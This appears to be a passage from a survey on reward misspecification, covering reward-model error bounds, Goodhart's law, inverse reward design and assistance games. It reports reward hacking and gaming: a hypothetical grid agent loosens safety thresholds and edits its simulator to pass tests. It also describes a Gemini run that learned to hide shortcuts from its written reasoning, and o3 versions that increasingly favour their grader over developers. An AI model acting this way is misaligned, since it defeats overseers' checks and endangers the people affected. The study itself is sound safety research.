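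In some tasks no data distribution is safe. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and there are more than 100 bad policies that visit entirely separate pairs, at least one of them must visit pairs that make up less than 1 percent of the data. Lukas Fluri, in a summary of the paper, gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. The training data may include many harmful answers marked as bad, but probably none in which a cat emoji replaces every space. There are a great many such styles, and the reward model could overrate any one of them without noticeably increasing its average error.

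The paper also uses a set of linear inequalities to describe exactly which distributions are safe for agents trained without any restraint. Computing the inequalities requires the true reward and the transition model, so anyone who can use this test does not need a learned reward.

These results are worst-case because a distribution counts as unsafe if even one bad reward model exists, however unlikely training is to produce it. Lukas Fluri expects deep learning to do better than the worst case, as it does elsewhere, and does not say how many of the failures seen in practice have this cause. The results show that a low average error gives no guarantee, which is a much weaker claim than that training will fail.

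### Penalties for unfamiliar behaviour

Developers of language models usually use regularisation, which means training the policy to maximise the proxy minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The reference policy is typically the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is large when the new policy often gives responses that the reference policy rarely gives.

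With regularisation, a low enough average error guarantees that the trained policy has lower regret than the reference policy, unless the reference policy was already the best available under the penalty. For a fixed error, unsafe distributions still exist, but bad behaviour has to be rarer in the data for a distribution to be unsafe than without regularisation, by a factor that depends on the strength of the penalty. Fluri and colleagues also prove a version for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward model is learned from people's choices between pairs of responses. In this version, training is unsafe if every prompt has some bad response that the reference policy gives with low enough probability. They expect real language models to meet this condition.

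A short calculation shows why the penalty doesn't close the gap. The best policy under a KL penalty has a known form,

$$\pi(a\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)\, e^{\eta\, \hat r(x,a)},$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $a$ the response, and $\eta$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. Let $\eta$ be 1. Suppose the reward model gives 0 to every response except a harmful one, which the reference policy produces one time in a million. For the trained policy to produce it half the time, the model must overrate it by about 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million. That adds only 0.000014 to the average error. If the response is a thousand times rarer, the model must overrate it by 20.7, which adds only 0.00000002. The rarer the response, the smaller the average error that is enough to make it common.

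An approximately correct reward works much better when its error is bounded at every point. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, study a learner whose set of possible reward functions doesn't contain the true one, but does contain one within $\zeta$ of it for every prompt and response. This misfit adds regret proportional to $\eta\zeta^2$ per round, so halving $\zeta$ divides the added regret by four. However, their learner receives noisy observations of the true reward throughout, while a language model training against a fixed reward model does not. Their objective also includes the KL penalty, so their regret isn't purely a loss of true reward. They also cite work suggesting that KL penalties can fail when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not rare enough.

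### Goodhart's law and when to stop

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Under this law, optimising a proxy reward should at first raise the true value and later lower it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this pattern geometrically.

They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, the list of discounted visit frequencies that Abel and colleagues' linear program uses to weight the rewards. Because a policy's value is linear in these frequencies, a reward function is a direction in the space of occupancy measures, and improving a policy means moving in that direction. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat sides, whose corners correspond to policies that don't randomise.

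A small example is a robot that divides its time between fetching coffee, carrying mail and standing idle. Coffee is truly worth 2 per unit of time, mail 1 and idling 0, but the proxy swaps the values of coffee and mail. The robot starts with a third of its time on each, for a true value of 1. The steepest way to raise the proxy is to replace idling with mail and keep coffee time the same, which also raises the true value. When no idle time is left, the robot spends a third of its time on coffee and two thirds on mail, and the true value is 1.33. After that, the proxy can increase only if mail replaces coffee, so the robot ends up carrying mail all the time and the true value falls back to 1. The proxy value rises throughout, from 1 to 1.67 to 2.

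In the general case, running out of idle time corresponds to hitting a side of the polytope. The path then has to turn and follow the side, and moving in the new direction may lower the true reward. The risk depends on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, after removing the parts that don't affect how they rank policies. If the angle is zero, they rank all policies identically. If it is below 90 degrees (it is 60 in the example), the first stretch of optimisation is sure to raise the true reward, provided it starts inside the polytope.

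The proxy's gain per unit of distance also shrinks as the path turns, and a stopping rule can use this. The supervisor chooses an angle $\theta$ that they believe is at least as large as the true one. Training stops when the next stretch would raise the proxy at less than $\sin\theta$ times its maximum rate. In the example the maximum rate is 1.41, so an angle of 60 degrees gives a threshold of 1.22. The first stretch raises the proxy at a rate of 1.41 and the second at 0.71, so training stops when the idle time runs out, which is where the true value peaks. If the supervisor had chosen 20 degrees, the threshold would have been 0.48, and training would have continued until the robot carried mail all day.

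Karwowski and colleagues prove that this rule prevents the decline if $\theta$ is large enough. If the gains along a path keep shrinking, the rule also picks the policy on that path with the best worst case over all true rewards within the angle. But it can't find a good policy that isn't on the path. The robot stops at 1.33, although fetching coffee all day would be worth 2.

The experiments testing the theory used grid worlds (some with a cliff), randomly generated environments and tree-shaped environments, with 30,400 combinations in all. For each true reward, a series of proxies was made by mixing in increasing amounts of a second random reward. The true value rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of cases. The stopping rule prevented all of these declines but gave up, on average, between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the angle was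 small.

The 19.3 percent figure should not be taken as the risk for a real proxy. A LessWrong commenter on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* objected that its geometric picture relies on random rewards, which are nearly at right angles to each other in high dimensions. The mixing partly answers this objection because it also produces proxies close to the true reward, but neither reward in these tests resembles one that a person would write. The remaining 80.7 percent are not all successes, because a policy can improve steadily and still end far from the best one.

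### Errors that help learning

All the bounds so far concern a policy that is optimal under the proxy, or the path of an idealised optimiser. Real training may stop long before it finds an optimum, and then an error in the proxy can affect how fast the agent learns as well as what it learns. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, 2026) show that some errors speed up progress on the true reward.

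They analyse policy gradient, the standard way to train language models with rewards, in a simplified setting with one prompt and a finite list of responses. When the responses share no features, the score that determines a response's probability grows at a rate of

$$\text{its probability} \times (\text{its reward} - \text{the current average reward}).$$

In one of their experiments, the best response has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8, and all others −1. If the policy initially gives the best response 1 percent of the time and the mediocre one 20 percent, the average reward is −0.62. The mediocre response's score grows at a rate of 0.284, about 18 times faster than the best one's rate of 0.016, and the policy soon gives the mediocre response almost every time. After that, the best response has a tiny probability and an advantage of only 0.2, so the policy nearly stops improving.

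If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy moves straight to the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved grows without limit as the initial probability of the best response shrinks. By the same mechanism, a small error that gives a bad response a middling reward can slow training, even though the proxy still ranks the best response first.

They then trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to follow two formatting instructions at once. One reward gave half credit for each instruction, and the other gave credit only when the model followed both. When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, the half-credit reward could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. In other cases half credit worked as well or better, so the result doesn't show that partial credit is worse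 in general.

The paper also qualifies the worst case of Fluri and colleagues. If the initial policy rarely gives certain responses, wrong rewards for them have almost no effect for a limited time, because training rarely reinforces them. For example, a cat-emoji answer may be optimal under the reward model but never appear. But this guarantee weakens quickly, because each additional unit of training time requires the initial probability of such responses to be at least 22,000 times smaller (with features of length 1).

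### How much information a safe reward needs

Marklund and colleagues make the strongest objection to this view in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They accept that a good enough proxy would be safe, but argue that specifying one in a complex world would take an impossible amount of information. They consider consequentialist rewards, which score outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them.

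Their measure is the mutual information between the proxy and the true reward, the number of bits that one contains about the other. They compare it with what a highly capable agent needs. This agent knows its environment perfectly and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Let $V^\dagger$ be the lowest true value that the supervisor considers safe. If the agent achieves at least this value on average, then

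$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\mathrm{att}}(o)}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\middle\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\right).$$

Here $\bar V$ is the true value the agent would achieve by optimising a reward unrelated to anyone's wishes, and $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that value. The divergence term is large when $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are both close to zero, which means good outcomes are rare and an arbitrary goal almost never leads to one. The attainability $p_{\mathrm{att}}(o)$ is the probability that a capable agent trying to bring about outcome $o$ would succeed, averaged over the environments it might face.

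We can think of the proxy as a ranked list of outcomes. The agent goes down the list and brings about the first outcome that turns out to be possible. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the agent will typically go through about a million entries. The supervisor must ensure that these entries are good, and it takes some number of bits to pick each one out from all the bad outcomes. The proof multiplies the number of entries by the bits needed for each.

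Incompetence is fairly harmless in this setting. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that is controlled by a randomly initialised neural network and falls over and lies there. It lacks the knowledge to do anything very good or very bad. A superintelligent robot with a random reward would rearrange the world to suit that reward, and almost none of the possible arrangements are good for people. In a more realistic example, a coding agent for an electricity grid is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. An incompetent agent couldn't get such a change accepted. The supervisor can patch this failure once they know about it, but there are too many other possible failures to list in advance.

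A weaker agent may therefore do better with the same proxy. Marklund and colleagues model this with a penalty for moving away from the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the supervisor's wishes. They prove that for any number of bits, however small, some proxy and some strength of penalty give a higher true value than those starting policies, provided the starting policies differ somewhat in true value. A slight preference for policies with a higher proxy reward helps as long as the two rewards are correlated among ordinary policies. Strong optimisation moves the agent away from ordinary policies to ones where the correlation no longer holds. They call this Goldilocks' Law. Karwowski and colleagues describe a similar rise and fall, but here the true value can fall far below its starting point. The theorem doesn't show how to find the right strength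 of penalty, and limiting the agent's capability also limits how much good it can do.

The strength of the objection depends on its assumptions and on the sizes of the numbers. The bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, for a safety threshold of 0.5, a $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ of 0.001 and an attainability of one in a million. Developers could easily supply that much. Marklund and colleagues have in mind terabytes to specify a single outcome and millions or billions of outcomes in the list, but nobody has measured these quantities for a real task.

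The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one is good gives no information about any other. Real preferences are far from independent, so Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes that share a reward. They argue that grouping changes little in their coding example, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together or not at all. The bound depends heavily on this assumption. If a group contains ten million outcomes, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, then at least one almost certainly is. The factor of a million disappears, and the bound in the example above drops to about 4 bits.

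For everyday tasks, the second picture seems more accurate. "Coffee on the desk, clean floor, everything else as usual" covers a vast number of detailed outcomes, and the robot can almost always bring about one of them. Marklund and colleagues could reply that "as usual" is a short description only for someone who already knows what is usual and why it matters, and that an agent able to transform the world would face many situations in which nothing is usual.

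The theorem also relies on two doubtful independence assumptions. The first is that what people value is unrelated to which outcomes are attainable, but people evolved in this world and mostly want things that can exist in it. The second is that the proxy contains no information about the environment beyond what the true reward contains. A reward model built on a pretrained language model violates this assumption because its training text describes both the world and what people want from it. The theorem also covers a reward that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues describe updating the reward during learning as one way to avoid the problem, and they leave open whether language models with frozen weights behave like the optimiser in the theorem.

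### What counts as a catastrophe

A regret bound by itself doesn't say whether the supervisor would have been better off without the agent. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, from November 2026, Marklund and colleagues propose two other reference points. The baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$ is the value of the future if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$ is the value of a future that has nothing to do with the supervisor's preferences. Formally, this future comes from the probability distribution with the shortest computer program, and it is independent of the true reward. Performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic, for an $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if

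$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}.$$

Any agent that falls below the baseline does some harm, and $\eta$ measures how much of the existing good it undoes. A robot that breaks a vase falls just below the baseline, so its $\eta$ is tiny.

In the worked example, the world's state is a position on a 48-by-48 grid with one good spot and one bad spot. People have already moved the state near the good spot, and without an agent they would keep moving it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from past efforts and 3.7 from future ones. A future unrelated to the location of the good spot is worth 0 on average. An agent that achieves a value of 3.9 is 0.5-catastrophic because it has undone half of the benefit.

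Marklund and colleagues use the computer game Minecraft to show that the orthogonal value matches the ordinary meaning of a catastrophe. A player has spent a long time building a city out of blocks. The simplest futures are a world of random blocks or one of empty air, and the city is gone in both. Both are still far better than the worst case. For a player afraid of spiders, that might be a city of giant spider-shaped buildings, which a misaligned agent has no particular reason to build. Marklund and colleagues therefore reject the worst policy as a reference point, although Fluri and colleagues use it to normalise regret.

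Regret bounds can show when having an agent is better than having none. If the best policy beats having no agent by more than $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, an agent with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ is certain to do more good than harm on average. Doing more good than harm is a much easier target than near-optimal behaviour, and it is probably what most supervisors mean by good enough.

Because the definition concerns averages, it can miss risks that matter for safety. In the grid example, an agent that achieves 10 with 99 percent probability and 0 otherwise averages 9.9. This is well above the baseline, so the definition does not count it as catastrophic, despite a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing everything. The orthogonal value also depends on the programming language. Marklund and colleagues argue that this makes no difference for languages in common use, but they have no proof.

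### Evidence from language models

Language models trained on imperfect rewards show several of these effects. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, cited by Karwowski and colleagues, optimised a language model against a learned reward model and scored the results with a separate "gold standard" reward. The gold score rose and then fell, and the decline was gentler for larger reward models and those with more training data. This fits the view that a better approximation allows more optimisation.

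It is harder to tell in advance which reward models are good. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model in place of the true reward. The standard quality measure is ranking accuracy, the share of cases in which a reward model prefers the better response. A version that ignores probably harmless mistakes usually predicted the results better. But the correlation between any of these measures and how much the language model improved stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so accuracy is a poor guide for developers choosing a reward model.

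A useful measure can become less reliable when it is made a training target, as happened in a training run at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how the run accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Before the penalty, the written reasoning was a fairly good guide to whether the model was taking a shortcut. Afterwards it was a worse guide, and anyone who looked only at the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. This was a single accidental run, not a controlled test of any theorem, but Google gives it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

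In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research tested versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a single training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader, the system that assigns its rewards, rewarded one behavior while its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often.

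The experiment covers one run and uses beliefs that the researchers put in the model, so it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. If the tendency is general, though, rare errors in a reward are less safe than Shang and colleagues' analysis suggests. They argue that training seldom reinforces responses that the model seldom gives, but a model that works out what its grader rewards could find such a response by reasoning, without having produced it before.

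## The view that a written reward is evidence about the task

A designer usually writes a reward with certain situations in mind, tests it there, and stops editing once the agent behaves well, so the reward goes unchecked in other situations. Bounds on average error don't help, because there is no data from situations the designer never thought of. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore want the agent to treat the written reward as an observation about what the designer wants, made with the situations the designer considered in mind, rather than as the definition of its task.

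In their example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to reach a target quickly, on dirt paths rather than grass where possible. She trains a system to recognise the terrain and bases the reward on its output. The robot then encounters lava, which was not in the system's training data. The reward for lava is arbitrary, so the robot may drive into it. Because Alice's tests contained no lava, a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in them. A robot that treats the written reward as evidence can work this out and conclude that it cannot tell which of the two rewards she meant.

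### Inferring the true reward

The method starts from the reward design problem, which Satinder Singh and colleagues defined in 2010. The problem has four parts: the true reward, a model of the training world, a set of proxy rewards that the designer could write, and a model of how an agent behaves under each proxy. The designer looks for the proxy whose behaviour scores highest under the true reward. Singh and colleagues studied agents with limited abilities, which sometimes do better with a reward other than the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that the designer is limited and may choose a poor proxy.

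Inverse reward design is the same problem in reverse. The agent sees the proxy and infers the true reward, using one assumption about designers: they are likely to write a proxy to the extent that it leads to truly good behaviour in the training world. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use rewards that are weighted sums of features, such as steps taken and coffee spilled. The assumption then becomes

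$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right),$$

where $\tilde w$ contains the weights the designer writes, $w^*$ the true weights, $\tilde M$ the training world, and $\tilde\phi$ the average features of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces there. The parameter $\beta$ measures the designer's skill. At zero they choose at random, and as it grows they almost always choose one of the best proxies.

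Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior, a probability for each possible true reward given the written one:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

$P(w)$ is the agent's prior, its belief before it saw the written reward. The normalising constant $\tilde Z(w)$ sums $\exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\phi)$ for the behaviour under every proxy the designer could have written, so the chosen behaviour is scored relative to the alternatives.

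Suppose the designer of the coffee robot can write a spill penalty of 20 or 50, and the robot considers true penalties of 20, 50 and 80 equally likely beforehand. In the training office, the short route spills one time in ten, so the robot takes the short route if the written penalty is 20 and the long one if it is 50, as before. The designer writes 50. With $\beta = 3$, the robot should now give a true penalty of 20 a probability of about 2 percent, and 50 and 80 about 49 percent each, because the long route is best in training under both. The difference between 50 and 80 matters in an office where the short route spills one time in twenty, because the short route is better there if the true penalty is 50 but worse if it is 80.

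With a lower $\beta$ of 1, the probabilities are 13, 41 and 46 percent. The robot slightly favours 80 because a designer with more to lose is less likely to choose badly. The written reward therefore usually gives only roughly equal support to rewards that lead to the same behaviour in training, but the support is exactly equal if they differ only in a feature that was absent from training. If the training office had no server room, the weight on entering server rooms cancels out of the formula, and the robot keeps its prior belief about that weight.

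Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare inverse reward design to how people interpret speech. A listener who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, although the words don't imply it, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. Models of this kind of inference begin with a literal listener, who knows only what the words mean. A speaker chooses words with that listener in mind, and a more sophisticated listener works out what the speaker probably meant. In inverse reward design, the speaker is the designer, and the literal listener is an agent that takes the reward at face value.

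### Computing the posterior and acting on it

The normalising constant is hard to compute because, with 20 features and ten possible weights for each, the designer could have written $10^{20}$ different rewards, and the agent must solve a planning problem for each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two approximations. One estimates the sum from a small random sample of proxies. The other, borrowed from inverse reinforcement learning (methods that infer a reward from observed behaviour), sums over trajectories instead of proxies. The agent works out how it would behave in training under the written reward, then infers a reward as if an expert had demonstrated that behaviour $\beta$ times. This approximation uses the written reward only as information about what behaviour is good in training.

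The agent must then act on its posterior. If it maximises expected reward, it ignores how uncertain it is, because this is equivalent to planning with the posterior's average reward. Suppose a new building has a one-step shortcut through a server room. The written reward doesn't mention server rooms, so the shortcut looks worth $10 - 1 = 9$. If the robot thinks the true weight on entering is equally likely to be −20, 0 or 20, the shortcut's expected value is still 9 and the robot takes it.

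Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use risk-averse planning instead. The agent samples reward functions from the posterior and chooses the plan with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. The shortcut's worst case is −11, so the robot stays in the corridor. If server rooms turn out to be harmless, it has unnecessarily given up as much as 4 in reward. The agent avoids unexpected opportunities as well as unexpected dangers, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it would avoid a giant pot of gold.

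Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because rewards have no natural zero. Suppose the agent shifts every sampled reward so that one of two actions scores zero. It will then choose that action unless the other is better under every sampled reward. The designer therefore has to choose where all the rewards should agree. If they agree on the starting state, a very uncertain robot stays where it is. If they agree on the average behaviour in training, the robot tries to reproduce what it would have encountered there. This second choice worked best in preliminary tests. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Dylan Hadfield-Menell said that his first attempt at risk-averse planning failed completely because of this problem. He concluded that if a designer wants different behaviour under uncertainty, "you have to say what to do in that case".

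When he was asked why an agent shouldn't just maximise expected utility, he replied that designers know some failures are catastrophic or irreversible, and that risk aversion is an easy way to include this knowledge without specifying exact probabilities. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it means the safe behaviour comes partly from an extra assumption and not from the inference.

### Lavaland

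The 2017 experiments used Lavaland, a simulated grid with dirt, grass, targets and lava. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps were 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared how often robots using each approximation of the posterior entered lava in the test maps with how often a robot that followed the written reward literally did.

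In two simple versions, the robot had sensors that identified each terrain. One version tested side effects. The robot could detect lava, but the training maps gave the designer no reason to set the reward weight for lava correctly. The other tested reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in its reward. Two sensors always agreed in training, but in the test lava looked like a target to one and like grass to the other. The literal robot could head for the lava, while the uncertain robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. Inverse reward design reduced visits to lava in both versions.

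Two harder versions had no lava detector. For each cell, the robot received 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The intended rewards were 1 for a target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When a linear model predicted these rewards directly from the numbers, inverse reward design worked about as well as in the simple versions. When a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, every method did much worse. A map usually has several lava cells, so the classifier had a good chance of labelling at least one as a target. The robot also had to reason about rewards from the classifier's output, which made it harder for the robot to identify what it didn't know.

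The experiments show that one method can prevent two kinds of failure in small worlds with linear rewards. However, no real designers took part, and the researchers built the central assumption about training into the tests.

### More evidence from the designer

A single written reward gives limited evidence about the task. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a shopping assistant for flights. Its user would pay \$5 to avoid a stopover and \$3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks the right flight in training, but forgets about overnight flights because the assistant never picked a bad one. With inverse reward design, the assistant can infer that her attitude to overnight flights is unknown, but not what it is.

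Mindermann and colleagues therefore let the designer choose repeatedly between a few rewards. One reward might pick a \$6 overnight flight and another an \$8 daytime flight. Neither flight is her favourite, but her choice shows how much she dislikes flying overnight. Picking the best of ten rewards has only ten possible answers, while pairwise choices can in principle reveal one of over 3.6 million complete rankings. With simulated users, as few as five choices from small random sets of rewards led to better behaviour in new situations than ordinary inverse reward design.

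In the studies in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), participants wrote a separate reward for each environment instead of tuning one reward until it worked in all of them. The method treats each reward as independent evidence about one true reward and multiplies the likelihoods. In a grid world and a task with a robot arm, participants took 51.4 percent less time on average, and the combined reward had 69.8 percent less regret in new environments. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. So that the true reward would be known, Ratner and colleagues showed participants the ideal behaviour and asked them to write a reward that produced it. The studies therefore tested whether people can turn a clear intention into numbers, not whether they have thought of everything they want.

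Designers can also look for the missing situations. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that generates environments where the current proxy is likely to cause high regret and queries the designer about them. Robotics experts confirmed that the environments it found led to undesirable behaviour. The method needs a realistic distribution of environments to draw from, and running reinforcement learning for every candidate reward takes too much computation.

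Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, no longer compute a posterior. They keep the written reward and learn a correction $g$ to add to it:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = \hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s').$$

In each round, the agent trains on the current reward, and a person compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human examples. The method then adjusts $g$ to fit these preferences. When the written reward already ranks two trajectories correctly, the method is biased towards leaving both rewards unchanged. When the ranking is wrong, it is biased towards lowering the worse trajectory's reward rather than raising the better one's. This reflects an assumption that designers' harmful mistakes mostly make bad behaviour look too good. The method relaxes both biases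 over time in case this assumption is wrong.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this on pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses, motorway traffic and a small world where the agent waters tomatoes. In the traffic task, the proxy reward was average speed, and the agent learned to block the on-ramp so that other cars couldn't join the motorway. Within the available number of preference comparisons, their method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch. It did better than the reference policy in all four tasks. The repaired insulin reward still failed when training continued for longer, and the preferences came from a simulation that knew the true reward. But the results suggest that even a bad written reward contains useful evidence, because correcting it took fewer comparisons than starting again.

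### Assistance games

If a written reward is only evidence, other human actions can be evidence too. An assistance game, as defined by Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, has two players, a human and an assistant, who act in the same environment and share a reward

$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta).$$

Here $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the human's and the assistant's actions. The parameters $\theta$ describe the task, and only the human knows them. The assistant infers $\theta$ from the human's actions and tries to maximise the true reward, which it shares with the human. It never receives a final reward function to optimise. Hadfield-Menell treats inverse reward design as an assistance game in which the human's action is to write down a reward. The off-switch game, in which the human may turn the robot off, is also an assistance game.

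Inferring a reward from a person's behaviour is not enough to assist them. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell describes a robot that watches someone wash their face and drink coffee. If the robot adopts the inferred reward as its own, it washes its own face and tries to drink coffee. A good assistant would have the coffee ready by the time the person finishes washing. People who know that a robot is learning from them may also act differently to teach it.

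Laidlaw and colleagues contrast assistance games with RLHF, where an assistant can benefit from deceiving the people who judge its responses. In an assistance game, it gains nothing by deceiving them because its score depends on the true reward. This advantage holds in the mathematical game, but a real training process still needs stand-ins for $\theta$ and the human.

For any fixed model of the human, the assistant's task is a partially observable MDP, in which part of the state, here $\theta$, is hidden. These problems are very hard to solve, and earlier experiments used fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a Minecraft game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, in which the assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan. An assistant trained with standard reinforcement learning barely helped, because its early attempts to place or break blocks were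 mostly mistakes, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict the plan and the person's next actions, and uses these predictions to search through possible moves. With a simulated human, it built about 27 percent of the house and reduced the human's actions from 200 to 158.

Real participants rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The higher-rated assistant also learned from corrections, so when a participant broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it removed others like them. This was a large step beyond toy problems, but every goal was still an arrangement of blocks on an 11-by-10-by-10 grid, so the assistant could represent any plan exactly.

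Tasks described in ordinary language have no such list of goals. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, use a language model to write several hypotheses about what the user wants and score how well each fits the conversation. The assistant then compares the expected benefit of acting with that of asking. In a household planning test, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of user preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model fine-tuned for the task. Other language models simulated the users. The assistant plans only a step or so ahead because solving the full game is infeasible.

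There are also limits on what any efficient method can achieve. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game that a human and an assistant play repeatedly. With ten possible preferences and ten actions each, there are $10^{20}$ joint policies. The paper's algorithms still run efficiently and, over many rounds, achieve at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent, of the reward of the best fixed joint policy. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which almost all complexity theorists think is false. The guarantee requires the human to follow a prescribed algorithm too, and the assistant sees the true reward it earned after each round, whereas an assistant that has only a written reward has neither advantage.

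Some games are much easier to solve. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person wants one of two block shapes. Shape A needs the next block at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot initially gives A a probability of 20 percent. The person wants A and places a block at the side. If the robot assumes the person is simply building, it raises that probability to only 33 percent and finishes the wrong shape. If it expects the person to be teaching it, it concludes that the person wants A, because someone who wanted B would have placed the block on top to rule out A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for a class of games like this one, such reasoning solves the whole game in a single step.

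Critics object that this is fragile if people aren't deliberately teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot responds more strongly to what people do, which gives people more control over the result whether or not the robot's model of them is accurate. But a person who wanted B and happened to place the side block first would now get A. People have more control only if they know how the robot will interpret their actions. Hadfield-Menell (2021) reaches a similar result for another game in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*. Treating actions purely as messages in that game can lead to optimal learning, but performance can be arbitrarily bad if the human and robot use different codes.

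An assistant may also be able to help without inferring a reward. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, argue that assistants trained on an inferred reward often finish tasks on their own when they should be helping the person do so. They train an assistant to maximise the user's empowerment, meaning the user's ability to bring about the changes they want. The 18 participants in their study preferred it to a strong alternative 78 percent of the time. This may work well for a coding assistant, but a supervisor who delegates a whole task still has to convey what the task is.

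### What the inference takes for granted

Bayesian inference can find the true reward only if the prior includes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of describing terrain by its colour values. Probably no weighted sum of red, green and blue comes close to what Alice wants, so no amount of evidence would lead the robot to the right reward. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation shows that a robot whose model omits something the person cares about may keep choosing worse actions however long it observes that person. If the coffee robot has no feature for noise, it can never infer that noise is why the supervisor dislikes a route.

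The agent must also know which situations the designer considered. If the coffee robot wrongly believes that the training office had a server room, it will take the missing penalty as a sign that entering is fine. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell distinguishes the environment where developers tested a system from the one they imagined while writing the reward. Developers can record their tests, but the agent has to guess what they imagined. He adds that designers often choose test environments to communicate what matters, a practice the 2017 model leaves out.

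Finally, the agent needs a correct model of how designers choose. Suppose the true spill penalty is 50 and the designer carelessly writes 20. A robot with $\beta = 3$ that initially considered both values equally likely would then assign 99.7 percent probability to the wrong one. With $\beta = 0.1$ it would assign only 54 percent, but it would learn just as little from a careful designer. The 2017 model also treats mistakes as random, although designers may make the same mistake repeatedly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues object that inverse reward design assumes the written reward already works almost perfectly in training, and their written rewards often didn't. Errors in models of people affect every method that learns a reward from human behaviour.

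Defenders of the view can reply that taking the written reward literally requires a stronger assumption. As Ratner and colleagues point out, an agent that optimises a written reward in a new environment assumes that it matches the true one there. Even a crude model of a fallible designer is more plausible than a model of one who never makes mistakes. The lava example also doesn't require the full theory, since the robot only needs to know that nobody tested the reward on lava, not what is wrong with lava. This reply works well for features that the robot can recognise as new, but not when the designer has misjudged something familiar, because the robot will then be confident in a reward that is wrong.

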